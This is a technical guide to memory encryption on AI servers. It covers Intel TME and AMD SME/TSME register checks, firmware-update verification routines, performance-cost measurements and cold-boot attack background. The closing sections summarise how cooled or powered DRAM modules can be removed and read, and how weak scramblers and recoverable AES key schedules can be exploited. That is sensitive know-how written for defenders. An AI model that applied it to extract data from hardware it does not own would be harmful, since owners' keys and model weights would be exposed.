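| 1 | The encryption hardware is on |
| 2 | 0 for a new key, 1 for a key restored after standby |
| 3 | The processor saves the key for standby |
| 4 to 7 | Algorithm for the basic TME key: 0 for AES-XTS-128, 2 for AES-XTS-256 |
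| 31 | Ordinary memory bypasses encryption |

The algorithm number is the position of the matching bit in register 981H, which is why 2 stands for 256-bit AES-XTS. With this layout, an operator can decode three typical values:

| Value | Bits set | State of the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0x23 | 0, 1 and 5 | TME is on with AES-XTS-256, and the settings are locked |
| 0x80000023 | 0, 1, 5 and 31 | The hardware is on, but ordinary memory is in plain text |
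| 0x1 | 0 | Encryption is off, and the settings are locked |

In 0x23, the final 3 is binary 0011, so the lock and enable bits are both set. The 2 is the algorithm number. The value 0x80000023 differs only in bit 31, so a tool that checked only bit 1 would wrongly report both servers as encrypted. Intel therefore specifies that software should check both bits.

Testing for exactly 0x23 is too strict, because TME can be on with other values. The value is 0x3 on a server with 128-bit keys, and it may be 0x27 on a machine that has resumed from standby, because bit 2 is set. A better test is to require that bits 0 and 1 are set and bit 31 is clear, and then to check the algorithm separately.

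An administrator can't tell from a value of 0x1 why encryption is off. The firmware may have disabled it on purpose, or the random number generator may have failed during activation. After such a failure, the processor leaves the settings unlocked, but the first system management interrupt, which briefly hands control back to the firmware, also sets the lock bit. The value could therefore be 0x1 in either case by the time an administrator checks it.

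On a server with TME-MK, the command-line tool `rdmsr` prints more digits because the upper half of the register holds the multi-key settings. With four KeyID bits and both plain AES-XTS algorithms allowed, the result could be 5000400000023, where the last eight digits, 00000023, are the low half. Four KeyID bits give 16 KeyIDs. If the firmware reserves three of those bits for TDX, KeyID 0 still uses the basic key, KeyID 1 is left for TME-MK, and TDX can have up to 14. The processor may keep some KeyIDs for internal use, so software should read the actual numbers from register 87H.

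### Switching on TSME or SME

Of AMD's modes, TSME takes the fewest steps to enable. The operator turns it on in the firmware menu, reboots and checks its status. Ostrovsky warns that a BIOS vendor may not expose the setting, so it's worth checking for it before buying servers.

SME needs the firmware and Linux to cooperate. The kernel guide distinguishes three states. SME is "supported" if the processor has the feature, "enabled" if the firmware has also made it available, and "active" only when the kernel is setting the C-bit in its page tables. The steps follow the same order:

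1. Enable SME in the firmware menu and reboot.
2. Query CPUID function 0x8000001f. Bit 0 of the EAX result shows that the processor supports SME.
3. Read the system configuration register, SYSCFG, at address 0xC0010010. Bit 23 must be 1.
4. Add `mem_encrypt=on` to the kernel's boot parameters and reboot. The kernel build must include support for AMD memory encryption.
5. Look in the kernel log for the message that SME is active.

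In Ostrovsky's worked example of steps 2 and 3, SYSCFG reads f40000 on his machine. The leading f is binary 1111, and its highest bit is bit 23, so SME is enabled. A reading of 740000, which differs only in that bit, would mean that SME is not enabled.

In his example, the CPUID query returns 0x16f in EBX. The lowest six bits give 47, the position of the C-bit, and the next six give 5, the number of physical address bits that the system loses when encryption is on. A processor with 48-bit physical addresses would have 43 left, enough to address 8 TB.

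This loss is one reason the firmware may leave bit 23 at 0. The firmware is supposed to set the bit only if the smaller address space still has room for everything in the system. If the firmware hasn't set it, Linux won't set it either, and `mem_encrypt=on` has no effect. An administrator who adds the boot parameter but doesn't check that encryption is active could run the server unencrypted without knowing it.

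Ostrovsky also provides a small kernel module that tests SME directly. It writes the string "my secret" to an encrypted page and reads it back normally. It then clears the C-bit in the page table and reads the same location again. The second read skips decryption and returns noise, which confirms that DRAM holds ciphertext.

The same test can't confirm TSME or TME. Both decrypt ordinary reads regardless of any C-bit, so software reads plaintext whether encryption is on or off. An operator has to rely on the status the processor reports or physically examine the DRAM contents.

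### Whether "SME active" proves anything about TSME

Linux reports the status of TSME in the file `tsme_status`, in the directory of the PCI device that represents the AMD Secure Processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the file contains 1 if TSME is active and 0 if it isn't. The file has existed since kernel 5.19, released in 2022. If it's missing, the kernel may be too old, or the Secure Processor may not report its settings to Linux. Encryption could still be on in either case, so an operator should treat the status as unknown until another check shows whether TSME is active.

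The kernel's "SME active" message doesn't indicate whether TSME is on. The flag behind the message means that the kernel itself has activated encryption, according to the description of a kernel patch that Lendacky (2022) approved in *crypto*. TSME works below the kernel and doesn't set that flag, so a server with TSME on and SME off encrypts all of its memory without printing the message.

To reduce this confusion, Petkov, in *crypto*, a patch from February 2024, added a separate log message for TSME. The possible messages are:

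| Linux log message | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "AMD Secure Memory Encryption (SME) active", or a newer wording | The kernel is setting C-bits; TSME may be on or off |
| "psp: TSME enabled" | TSME is on and the kernel isn't using SME |
| "psp: Both TSME and SME are active", with a note that SME is unnecessary | Both are on |
| None of these | Nothing certain, because older kernels don't print the TSME message |

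SYSCFG bit 23 shows whether the operating system can use the C-bit. The kernel takes the TSME status from the security processor, so reading bit 23 can't replace checking `tsme_status` either.

### How part of memory can stay unencrypted

Some of the server's memory may be in plain text even when a status register shows that encryption is on. TME bypass is the largest such gap on Intel, since it can expose all ordinary memory. TME-MK allows a smaller gap because software can configure each KeyID to use its own key, the basic TME key or no encryption. A hypervisor could therefore assign a VM to a KeyID that leaves its pages unencrypted, and register 982H would not show this.

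Intel also lets the firmware exclude one range of physical addresses from TME. The exclusion applies only to KeyID 0 and is meant mainly for memory that the operating system doesn't use, but Intel doesn't restrict what the firmware puts there. If bit 11 of register 983H is 0, there is no excluded range. If it's 1, register 984H gives the start of the range, and the mask in 983H gives its size. For example, if the lowest set bit in the mask is bit 26, the range covers 2^26 bytes, or 64 MB. A small range that stays the same from boot to boot is probably harmless, but a range of several gigabytes could hold part of a model, so the operator should ask the server's manufacturer about it.

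Memory that isn't attached to the processor's own controllers is harder to assess. Compute Express Link (CXL) is a connection standard that lets operators add memory on expansion cards, which an AI server might use for its attention cache. Such a card has its own memory controller, and Intel warns that the TME registers don't necessarily describe what external controllers can do. The registers may not even describe every type of memory on the processor's own controllers.

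For these cases, the firmware gives the operating system a memory map in which the attribute `EFI_MEMORY_CPU_CRYPTO` marks the ranges that the processor can encrypt. On Linux, the boot parameter `efi=debug` prints this map in the kernel log. The operator still needs to check register 982H to know whether the processor is encrypting the marked ranges. The attribute also doesn't cover any encryption that the external controller may have of its own.

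AMD's encryption engines are also in the on-chip controllers, so an operator who adds CXL memory to an EPYC server should get written confirmation that TSME covers it.

Under SME, any page without the C-bit is unencrypted. The kernel may leave the bit off to save time on data that isn't sensitive or to share a buffer with a device. Page tables have several levels, and the C-bit in each entry applies only to the page or table that the entry points to. The kernel guide gives an example in which the top-level table is encrypted but a table below it isn't, because the entry pointing to it lacks the bit. The "SME active" message doesn't show these exceptions. TSME has no such exceptions, which is a strong reason to use it on an AI server where the goal is to encrypt everything.

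### Device addressing and GPU drivers under SME

GPUs and network cards read and write host memory by DMA, and under SME they must also use the C-bit. Kaplan and colleagues explain that a device reaches an encrypted page by sending the page's ordinary address with bit 47 set. The memory controller then decrypts the data on its way to the device, as it does for a processor core, so the device needs no key and does no decryption itself.

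Some devices can't send addresses long enough to include the C-bit. If the C-bit is bit 47, a device must support 48-bit addresses to set it, and some older devices support only 32-bit addresses. The server's IOMMU, a unit that translates the addresses devices use, can convert a device's short address into a full one with the C-bit set. However, many operators put the IOMMU in pass-through mode for speed, and it doesn't translate addresses in that mode.

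Without translation, Linux copies data between the encrypted pages and unencrypted buffers that the device can reach. This slows transfers and leaves data in the buffers readable in DRAM, which on a GPU server could include the model's weights. Before choosing SME, an operator should compare the number of address bits the GPU supports with the C-bit position from CPUID.

Linux has at least one documented conflict between SME and a GPU driver. When SME is active, the `amdgpu` driver won't start on AMD's Raven chips, which combine a processor and graphics for laptops and desktops. According to a comment in the driver's source code, Raven's display function needs the IOMMU to leave addresses unchanged because of hardware bugs, but SME needs the IOMMU to translate them because the C-bit is beyond the range that the graphics unit can address. An AI server wouldn't contain this chip, but the case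 shows that adding `mem_encrypt=on` can stop a GPU that previously worked.

TSME and plain TME avoid the problem because neither uses an address bit to request encryption. The memory controller encrypts and decrypts a device's transfers whatever address the device sends. With TME-MK, the hypervisor can put a guest's KeyID in the IOMMU's tables, so devices and their drivers don't have to change either.

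### TSME disappears from consumer Ryzen chips

In April 2026, a Linux user called Ben Kilpatrick installed a new operating system on a PC with a Ryzen 7 9700X processor. TechSpot reports that he routinely checks that hardware security features are on. He had enabled TSME in the firmware menu, but the check indicated that his memory wasn't encrypted.

The motherboard maker MSI then compared two processors on the same board with the same BIOS. According to Constantin, the TSME status was 1 with a Ryzen PRO chip and 0 with a consumer chip. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, traces the removal to version 1.2.7.0 of AGESA, the base firmware that AMD supplies to board makers for their BIOS updates.

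AMD said on 19 June that a recent update had removed the BIOS option for TSME from "certain non-PRO Ryzen 9000-series desktop processors" and that a July release would restore it (PC Perspective, *AMD Seems To Have Silently Cut TSME Memory Encryption From Consumer Chips*, 2026). On 25 June, Uko reported that ASUS had already restored the option in test BIOS versions for some boards, but that board makers had not yet published final releases (*ASUS beta BIOS updates restore Ryzen 9000 memory encryption*, 2026).

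AMD's statement describes a missing menu option, but Kilpatrick's menu still had the option, and it did nothing. A server operator who checked the firmware settings after an update would have seen TSME still set to "enabled" and missed the failure, which only the status reading exposed. A more ordinary failure occurs when an update resets the menu to its defaults and the default is "off". The server then restarts without encryption but otherwise works normally.

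### A check to repeat after every firmware update

Kilpatrick used the Host Security ID tests in `fwupd`, the Linux firmware-update tool. An administrator can run them with `fwupdmgr security` and look for the line "Encrypted RAM". Hughes (2021), in the kernel mailing list discussion *x86*, explains that the tests run and log their results at every boot, and that the server-monitoring service Insights includes them. This makes them convenient for a large fleet. The "Encrypted RAM" line is more useful than the overall security level, because fwupd's *Host Security ID Specification* assigns the lowest level by default when no tests can run.

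The "Encrypted RAM" line in `fwupd` can be wrong. Launchpad's *"Encrypted RAM" show Enabled after run "fwupdmgr security --force" command*, an Ubuntu bug report, describes a Lenovo workstation with an Intel Xeon processor. The standard `fwupd` on Ubuntu 22.04 reported encrypted memory even though TME was off. A newer test version on the same system reported "Not Supported" whether TME was on or off. On Ubuntu 24.04 with kernel 6.8, the result matched the firmware setting. A fleet operator should therefore read the hardware status directly and use `fwupd` as a secondary check.

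These commands, run as root, cover the modes that encrypt ordinary memory. The comments give the expected results.

```
# Intel with TME
modprobe msr
rdmsr -a -f 1:0   0x982    # 3: locked and on
rdmsr -a -f 31:31 0x982    # 0: no bypass
rdmsr -a -f 7:4   0x982    # 2: AES-XTS-256 (0 for 128-bit keys)
rdmsr -a -f 11:11 0x983    # 0: no excluded range

# AMD with TSME
cat /sys/bus/pci/devices/*/tsme_status           # 1
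cat /sys/bus/pci/devices/*/bootloader_version    # record this

# AMD with SME
modprobe msr
rdmsr -a -f 23:23 0xC0010010    # 1
journalctl -k | grep SME        # must include "SME" as active
```

The `-a` option reads the register on every processor core, so the result covers all sockets. The `bootloader_version` file, available since kernel 6.4, gives the version of AMD's AGESA bootloader. Recording this version lets the operator link a change in status to a particular update.

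The check works best as a fixed routine:

1. Before the update, save the firmware version and the output of the commands. On Intel servers with CXL or other added memory, also save the memory map with its `EFI_MEMORY_CPU_CRYPTO` attributes.
2. Install the update on one server of each model and reboot it. Keep model weights and storage credentials off the machine for now.
3. Run the commands again and compare the results with the saved ones. Count an error, a missing file or a changed excluded range as a failure.
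4. If the server passes, allow it to load weights and continue with the rest of the fleet, running the same comparison on each machine. If it fails, correct the setting or go back to the previous firmware.

The operator should also run the check once on a server with encryption switched off, to confirm that it detects unencrypted memory. This test would have revealed the fault in the Ubuntu tool that always reported memory as encrypted.

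It's worth running the same commands at every boot, before the serving or training software starts, because on Intel a failure of the random number generator can leave encryption off even if nobody has changed the firmware.

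## Measuring the performance cost on AI servers

Memory encryption slows a server mainly when a core has to wait for data from DRAM. On recent server processors, it adds about 10 nanoseconds to each wait and lowers peak memory bandwidth by a few percent. A server that runs a model on its CPU can lose a few percent of its performance. A GPU server usually loses far less, because it does most of its work in GPU memory, which TME and SME don't encrypt.

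### Where the delay comes from

Decryption can't start until the ciphertext arrives. AES then takes time because each round depends on the result of the previous one. AES-128 has 10 rounds and AES-256 has 14.

Wang and colleagues measured the delay TME adds to memory reads on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314. Their test program read from 128 MB of memory, far more than fits in the processor's 24 MB cache. Each location held the address of the next one to read, a technique called pointer chasing, so the processor could have only one read in progress at a time. They also fixed the clock speed and switched off prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before a program requests it. Over ten runs, reads took an average of 10 ns longer with TME on.

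Most programs overlap their reads, which hides much of the delay that encryption adds. Suppose a read takes 100 ns without encryption and 110 ns with it. A program that chases pointers takes 10% longer because each read must finish before the next can start. A core that keeps 20 reads in progress fetches 20 lines of 64 bytes every 100 ns, or 12.8 GB/s, and encryption reduces this to 11.6 GB/s. Forty such cores could request 512 GB/s without encryption and 465 GB/s with it, but if the DIMMs can deliver only 400 GB/s, the cores get 400 GB/s either way.

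Intel says encryption overhead is less apparent for writes than for reads because the controller encrypts a line only when it leaves the cache, and the core doesn't wait for that.

How much encryption slows a whole program depends on how predictably the program reads memory. Wang and colleagues tested 12 programs with irregular access, most of them graph algorithms such as PageRank, which ran at 91% of their unencrypted speed on average. They had no machine with 256-bit keys, so they simulated one by raising the delay to 14 ns, in proportion to the number of encryption rounds. The same programs then ran 13% slower. Programs with regular access kept 96.6% of their speed in simulation, because prefetching hides most of the delay.

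Model weights also benefit from prefetching when the processor reads them in order. The processor reads lookup tables in a less regular pattern, but the DeepSeek model in Huang and Liu's tests reads at most about 16,000 cache lines from each table per generation step. Even if the processor fetched those lines one at a time, an extra 10 ns per line would add only 0.16 ms per table.

Wang and colleagues' counter-based design, Counter-light Encryption, would remove most of the delay. The controller keeps the AES results for common counter values in a small table. Each line's counter is stored in its error-correction data, so it arrives with the line, and the controller can usually look up the AES result instead of calculating it. Updating the counters on writes takes extra bandwidth, so the controller switches to ordinary encryption for writes when memory traffic exceeds 60% of the maximum.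 In simulation, irregular programs ran at 98% of their unencrypted speed. In the worst case, with very little bandwidth available, the design was 1.4% slower than ordinary encryption.

### Tests of encryption alone

Cloudflare published an early server test of TSME in February 2020. The test used a second-generation EPYC 7642 with eight 32 GB DIMMs and ran STREAM, a benchmark that measures the highest sustained memory bandwidth by processing long arrays. Bandwidth fell by 2.6% to 4.2% with TSME enabled, with a mean of 3.7%.

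Cloudflare's average loss across all 11 data points was only 0.699%, but that average is a poor guide to AI servers because the other tests included cryptographic routines that need little memory and a web test that kept requesting the same 10 kB image. A server that streams weights from DRAM uses memory much more like STREAM does. Cloudflare checked the setting only by the kernel's "SME active" message, so the server may have been using SME instead, but the bandwidth result should hold for either mode.

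Two processor generations later, the losses were similar even though AMD had doubled the key length. Larabel (2022), in *AMD SME Benchmark Genoa*, tested a server with two EPYC 9654 processors with SME off and then on:

| Workload | SME off | SME on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM, building the mesh for a fluid simulation | 25.07 s | 27.10 s | 8.1% |
| OpenFOAM, running the simulation | 22.08 s | 22.13 s | 0.2% |
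| HPCG, a supercomputer benchmark | 88.39 GFLOP/s | 87.15 GFLOP/s | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 image recognition on the processor | 1,962 images/s | 1,911 images/s | 2.6% |
| BERT, labelling words in a text, on the processor | 84.28 items/s | 83.82 items/s | 0.5% |

The 8.1% loss was the largest in the set, but Larabel gives no error range for it, though he does for most of the other tests. Graph500, a graph benchmark with irregular memory access, lost up to 5%. All seven neural-network tests with the DeepSparse inference software lost 0.5% to 2.6%. A few unrelated programs ran slightly faster with SME on, which must be noise.

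Intel tested TME-MK with Microsoft Azure on a third-generation Xeon server. Intel ran the same workloads in the same kind of virtual machine with encryption on and off, so the overhead of virtualization cancels out. Throughput fell by at most 2.2%, including when 18 virtual machines shared the server. For virtual machines that stayed on one processor, reads that missed the cache took up to 11.6 ns longer, close to the 10 ns that Wang and colleagues measured on a Xeon of the same generation.

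Intel's workloads included BERT, a small language model, in a virtual machine spread over both processors. Its reads took 22 ns longer on one processor, but they also varied by 22.4 ns between identical runs, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from encryption. The throughput losses were also within the variation between runs. The 2.2% is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a measured effect of encryption.

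### When the encrypted run is also a virtual machine

Studies of confidential VMs often report larger losses, partly because they change several things at once. In *Evaluating Trusted Execution Environment Performance for Genome Sequence Alignment*, Keßler, Nieroda and colleagues (2025) used EPYC 9654 servers to test a program that matches DNA fragments to a reference genome, with ten runs per configuration. They report an overhead of 10.4% for SME and over 20.9% for SEV plus SME. However, the SME runs used a virtual machine and the baseline runs didn't, so the 10.4% includes virtualization overhead.

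Their bandwidth results also suggest that encryption wasn't the main cause of the larger loss. STREAM reached 443 GB/s without encryption or virtualization. The loss was "marginal" in the virtual machine with SME, but 55.4% with SEV added. SEV and SME use the same encryption engine, so a different key alone shouldn't halve the bandwidth.

Memory placement is a more likely explanation. On a server with two processors, each processor reaches its own DIMMs faster than the other's, which is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). A virtual machine whose memory is all attached to one processor uses only half of the server's memory channels. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) found this problem on first-generation EPYC processors. The hypervisor pins all of an SEV guest's memory when the guest starts, and with the default placement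 some programs took up to three times as long as they did without virtualization. Spreading the memory across the NUMA nodes removed most of the SEV overhead. Keßler and colleagues may have run into the same problem.

In *Performance Overheads of Confidential Virtual Machines*, Yan and Gopalan kept each virtual machine on one processor to control for placement and used an ordinary virtual machine as the baseline. On EPYC 7763 processors, with five runs per test, SEV and its successors slowed memory-intensive work by at most 4.3% and a latency-sensitive compression benchmark by at most 2.5%. Cloudflare and Larabel found similar losses without confidential VMs.

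Input and output slow down far more, because a confidential VM has to exchange this data with the hypervisor through shared memory. Yan and Gopalan measured losses of up to 56% for disk access and 36% for network traffic. A confidential VM also takes up all of its memory from the start. The largest one they tested occupied 120 GB on the host while idle, compared with about 4 GB for an ordinary VM of the same size.

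Intel's results for TDX are similar. Compared with a virtual machine on a server with all encryption off, a TDX guest lost 2.77% on the LINPACK benchmark, 3.81% on BERT and up to 4.5% on a Java benchmark that is sensitive to memory latency. A database that handled only writes over the network lost 25%. Even the smaller losses include some overhead that doesn't come from encryption, since every timer interrupt in a TDX guest triggers a slow switch into the TDX module and back. For SEV-SNP, Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs* (2026) puts the typically reported overhead at 2% to 10%.

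### Language models on the processor

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on fifth-generation Xeon processors and separated the cost of virtualization from the cost of TDX. Their results for a single processor were:

| Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine against bare metal | 1.82–5.38% |
| TDX against an ordinary virtual machine | 3.02–7.01% |
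| TDX against bare metal | 5.51–10.68% |
| SGX against bare metal | 4.80–6.15% |

The 3.02% to 7.01% figure is the closest to the slowdown from encryption alone, but it also includes other TDX overheads, such as address translation. TDX used 2 MB memory pages even when the operator had reserved 1 GB pages, and the smaller pages alone added 3.19% to 5.20% overhead in a two-processor test. SGX avoids virtualization, but its losses include the overhead of entering and leaving the enclave.

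The performance loss from TDX depends heavily on batch size, the number of sequences the model processes together. With 8-bit weights, the loss was 9% to 11% for small batches and 6% or less at a batch size of 64. With 16-bit weights, it fell to 2% at that size. The cores do more calculation for every weight they read when the batch is large, so they spend less of their time waiting for memory. The loss rose again for inputs above 2,048 tokens because the attention cache caused so many cache misses.

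Chrapek and colleagues also found settings that reduced performance more than the encryption did. With the model spread over two processors, the performance loss rose to between 12.11% and 23.81%. TDX encrypts the link between the processors, and its driver ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. Sub-NUMA clustering, a firmware option that divides one processor into several memory regions, increased the overhead from about 5% to 42%. An operator who sees losses of this size has reason to check memory placement before attributing them to AES.

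A poorly matched baseline can make encryption appear to speed up a model. In *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more than twice as fast under TDX as in an ordinary container, while a 14-billion-parameter model ran slower. Encryption can't double a processor's speed, so the two setups must have differed in some other way.

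Results for confidential GPUs are even less useful for estimating the slowdown from DRAM encryption. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% performance loss on an H100 in confidential mode, but this comes mainly from GPU programs starting more slowly and from protecting transfers, which need extra copies between trusted and untrusted memory, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.

### AMD's advice to switch TSME off

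AMD's *BIOS Settings*, which applies to all of its Instinct GPUs, recommends disabling memory encryption (TSME) for optimal performance with EPYC 9004 processors. AMD's guide to the MI300X GPU gives the same setting and says the listed settings should be the BIOS defaults, so a new MI300X server may arrive with its DRAM unencrypted.

AMD gives no measurement to support this advice, and its only comment on the entry is "Memory encryption". The advice is probably there because the list is meant to maximize speed, since it also sets power management to maximum performance and disables some low-power states. AMD writes "Required" next to several settings, including the IOMMU, but not next to TSME, so nothing in the list suggests that the GPUs need encryption off.

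Turning TSME off probably speeds up a GPU workload by a fraction of a percent, and the published measurements don't justify leaving model weights readable on the DIMMs for that gain. AMD says that its MI300X settings, which turn TSME off, must be used for its qualification process. An operator can qualify the server with those settings, then turn TSME on and measure the difference before loading any valuable weights.

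### Three estimates

**GPU training.** Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, and host memory determines the speed for 5% of that time, or 0.5 seconds. If encryption makes that part 4% slower, it takes 0.52 seconds and the whole step takes 10.02 seconds:

```
slowdown of the step = 5% × 4% = 0.2%
```

Over a 30-day run, this slowdown adds about 1.4 hours. A system that stores and updates its optimizer state in host memory might depend on that memory for 30% of each step, which would make the slowdown 1.2%. If the host updates the optimizer state while the GPUs are doing other work, the step may not slow down at all.

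When an AI server runs inference on its processor, the processor has to read nearly all of a dense model's weights to generate one token for a single user. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, that is 70 GB per token. At the 443 GB/s that Keßler and colleagues measured, memory bandwidth limits the server to 6.3 tokens per second. If encryption reduces that bandwidth by 4%, the limit also falls by 4%, to 6.1. The loss would be smaller with larger batches.

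Loading a model with 1 TB of weights from storage at 50 GB/s takes 20 seconds. The data may cross the memory bus four times on its way to the GPUs: once into the page cache, twice while the processor copies it to a staging buffer, and once when the GPUs read it. Four crossings would total 200 GB/s of memory traffic. DRAM that can deliver 443 GB/s without encryption, or 425 GB/s after a 4% loss, can handle this traffic, so loading takes 20 seconds with or without encryption.

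The result changes if storage is no longer the slowest part. With the weights already in the page cache and no staging copy, the GPUs might read them as fast as DRAM allows, and loading 1 TB would take 2.35 seconds with encryption and 2.26 without. The slowdown is larger with a loader that uses a single core. At the per-core rates assumed earlier, 11.6 GB/s with encryption and 12.8 GB/s without, loading 1 TB would take 86 seconds instead of 78. Using more cores would save far more time than switching encryption off.

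### A before-and-after test

These estimates depend on how a particular server uses its memory, so an operator should measure the cost on one machine of each type. Part of the test runs with encryption off, which leaves everything in DRAM readable to a physical attacker, so the operator can use a public model of similar size and design instead of the valuable one.

| Measurement | Method | Likely effect of encryption |
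|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | STREAM on all cores, with arrays much larger than the caches | Up to about 5% lower |
| Memory latency | Pointer chasing with prefetching off, a fixed clock speed and 2 MB pages | About 10 to 15 ns higher |
| Model load time | Once with an empty page cache and once with the weights already in it | None if storage is the bottleneck; small if DRAM is |
| Tokens per second | The batch sizes and input lengths used in production, plus a batch size of 1 | Close to zero on GPUs; up to several percent on the processor |
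| Training step time | The median of several hundred steps after warm-up | Usually well under 1% |

On AMD GPU servers, the ROCm Bandwidth Test also measures transfers between host memory and the GPUs, which can help explain a change in load time.

The procedure is:

1. Fix everything except encryption. Use the same firmware version, DIMMs, clock settings and software, and assign the program to the same cores and memory each time. Switch off automatic NUMA balancing, in which Linux moves data between processors while a program runs.
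2. Change only the encryption setting, reboot, and confirm the new state from the status registers or `tsme_status`. On Intel, keep TME bypass off in the encrypted runs.
3. Run every test several times and record the median and the spread.
4. Switch encryption back and repeat, alternating between the two states until each has had at least five boots. Alternating prevents a gradual change, such as a warmer room, from looking like an effect of encryption.
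5. Compare the boots rather than pooling all the runs, because runs within one boot may share the same memory placement.

The number of repetitions determines how small a loss the test can detect. If independent results typically vary by 1%, ten in each state leave an uncertainty of about 0.45% in the difference between the averages. That is enough to detect a 4% loss in tokens per second, but detecting a 0.2% loss in training speed would take about 200 results in each state. For GPU training, it's more practical to show that the loss is below 1%.

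An operator who plans to use confidential VMs should test four configurations: bare metal without encryption, bare metal with TME or TSME, an ordinary VM on the encrypted host, and a confidential VM. Comparing each configuration with the previous one shows how much encryption, virtualization and the confidential VM each reduce performance.

If the latency test shows no increase when encryption is supposedly on, the server may still be writing unencrypted data to DRAM because of a configuration mistake, such as leaving TME bypass on.

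## Judging protection against stolen modules and cold-boot attacks

DRAM does not lose its contents immediately when the power goes off. A cold-boot attack uses that delay to read the memory after restarting the machine or moving the modules to another one. AMD (2018) describes this attack when it introduces SME, and Intel says it brought TME to business laptops to stop thieves from crashing a stolen machine and reading its memory. Both features protect well against an attacker who reads memory once. The exceptions mostly involve non-volatile memory and standby.

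### Why DRAM keeps data without power

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. As the charge leaks away, the cell falls to its "ground state", which is 0 for some cells and 1 for others, depending on the wiring. To prevent this, the system refreshes every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells could hold their data for much longer without a refresh, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Charge leaks more slowly at low temperatures, so cooling a module gives an attacker more time to read its data.

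In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured this persistence, called remanence, on six computers. They filled memory with a pseudo-random pattern, cut the power for a set time and counted the wrong bits. A fully decayed module has about 50% wrong bits, because the other half match by chance. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest-decaying module lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35.

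They then cooled modules to about −50 °C with an ordinary duster spray before cutting the power. These are results from three of the computers:

| Memory type and year of computer | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 40 seconds | 50% | 0.025% |
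| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

After an hour in liquid nitrogen, only 0.17% of a module's bits were wrong. The decay stops once the module is in a running machine, which refreshes it again, so the attacker only has to hurry during the move.

### Keys survive damage better than weights

An attacker can recover an encryption key even if a few of its bits are wrong. Software that uses AES usually keeps a key schedule in memory, which is a longer series of values calculated from the key. Because these values depend on each other, an attacker can use them to find and correct errors. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed. They used such methods to defeat three disk-encryption products, BitLocker, TrueCrypt and FileVault.

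Model weights have no comparable redundancy. If 1% of bits are wrong at random, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain an error, and if 10% are wrong, 57% do. However, server modules store error-correction data, which could help a thief repair some of the damage. For an attacker with a poor copy of memory, the key to the disk that holds the weights may be a better target than the weights.

### Measurements on DDR4 and DDR5

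Newer modules usually lose their data faster, but modules vary widely. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) reports that a 4 GB DDR4 desktop module at 19 to 20 °C had 6% wrong bits after 10 seconds without power, 23% after 30 seconds and 46% after a minute. A DDR5 laptop module lost everything in under a second.

3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) extends the tests to 12 modules. Only the same DDR4 module kept data for more than a few seconds, and an 8 GB module from its product family lost its contents almost immediately. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) therefore recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a machine unattended, unless the owner has tested its memory.

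All three modules on 3mdeb's DDR5 desktop board showed 50% wrong bits as soon as power returned. This is weak evidence of fast decay, because a memory scrambler with a new starting value would produce the same result even if every cell had kept its charge. 3mdeb doesn't report the scrambler setting. It also ran each series only once and didn't cool the modules. Memory in a busy AI server runs warmer than in 3mdeb's test machines, so an attacker who doesn't cool it should have less time.

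In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested cooling on newer memory, using five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within 3 seconds. Cooled to about −25 °C, they kept 90% to 99% of their charge during a transfer of about 5 seconds.

An attacker can also try to keep the module powered during the move. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) connected DDR4 laptop modules to an external supply before removing them. At room temperature, between 12% and 76% of the data remained, depending on the module. Their headline figure of 94% is less relevant to a theft because they had first placed the data in the positions that retain data best, and a victim's data wouldn't be arranged that way.

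Soldering memory to the board doesn't rule out these attacks. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) presents a low-cost robot that cools soldered DDR1, DDR2 and DDR3 chips in embedded devices to extract their contents.

### Why scrambling isn't encryption

A thief who removes a DDR4 module from an unencrypted server usually finds scrambled data, because the memory controller XORs each 64-byte line with a pseudo-random pattern before writing it and XORs it with the same pattern when reading it. In Intel's scramblers, the pattern depends on part of the address and a seed that the firmware sets at boot.

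The weakness is that XOR with zero changes nothing. If a line contains only zeros, the scrambled line in DRAM is the pattern itself:

```
data        00000000
pattern     10110010
in DRAM     10110010
```

Memory contains many such lines. Yitbarek and colleagues found that Intel's sixth-generation Core processors used only 4,096 patterns per memory channel, although the DDR3 generation had used just 16. The bytes within each pattern also followed fixed relationships, so the researchers could recognise a bare pattern without knowing what the line had contained. Less than 16 MB of a memory image was enough to find all the patterns, even on a heavily loaded machine.

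They then moved a cooled DDR4 module to another machine, copied its contents and searched for AES key schedules. The search recovered the master keys of an encrypted VeraCrypt disk. Searching an 8 GB image took just over 21 hours on an eight-core Xeon. At that rate, one such machine would need about seven months to search 2 TB, but an attacker can divide the search among many machines.

The tests covered Intel desktop and laptop chips launched between 2011 and 2015, and later scramblers may be harder to undo. But a scrambler can prevent electrical problems on the bus even if its patterns are predictable. With AES, someone who knows both the plaintext and ciphertext of a line still can't calculate the key or decrypt other lines.

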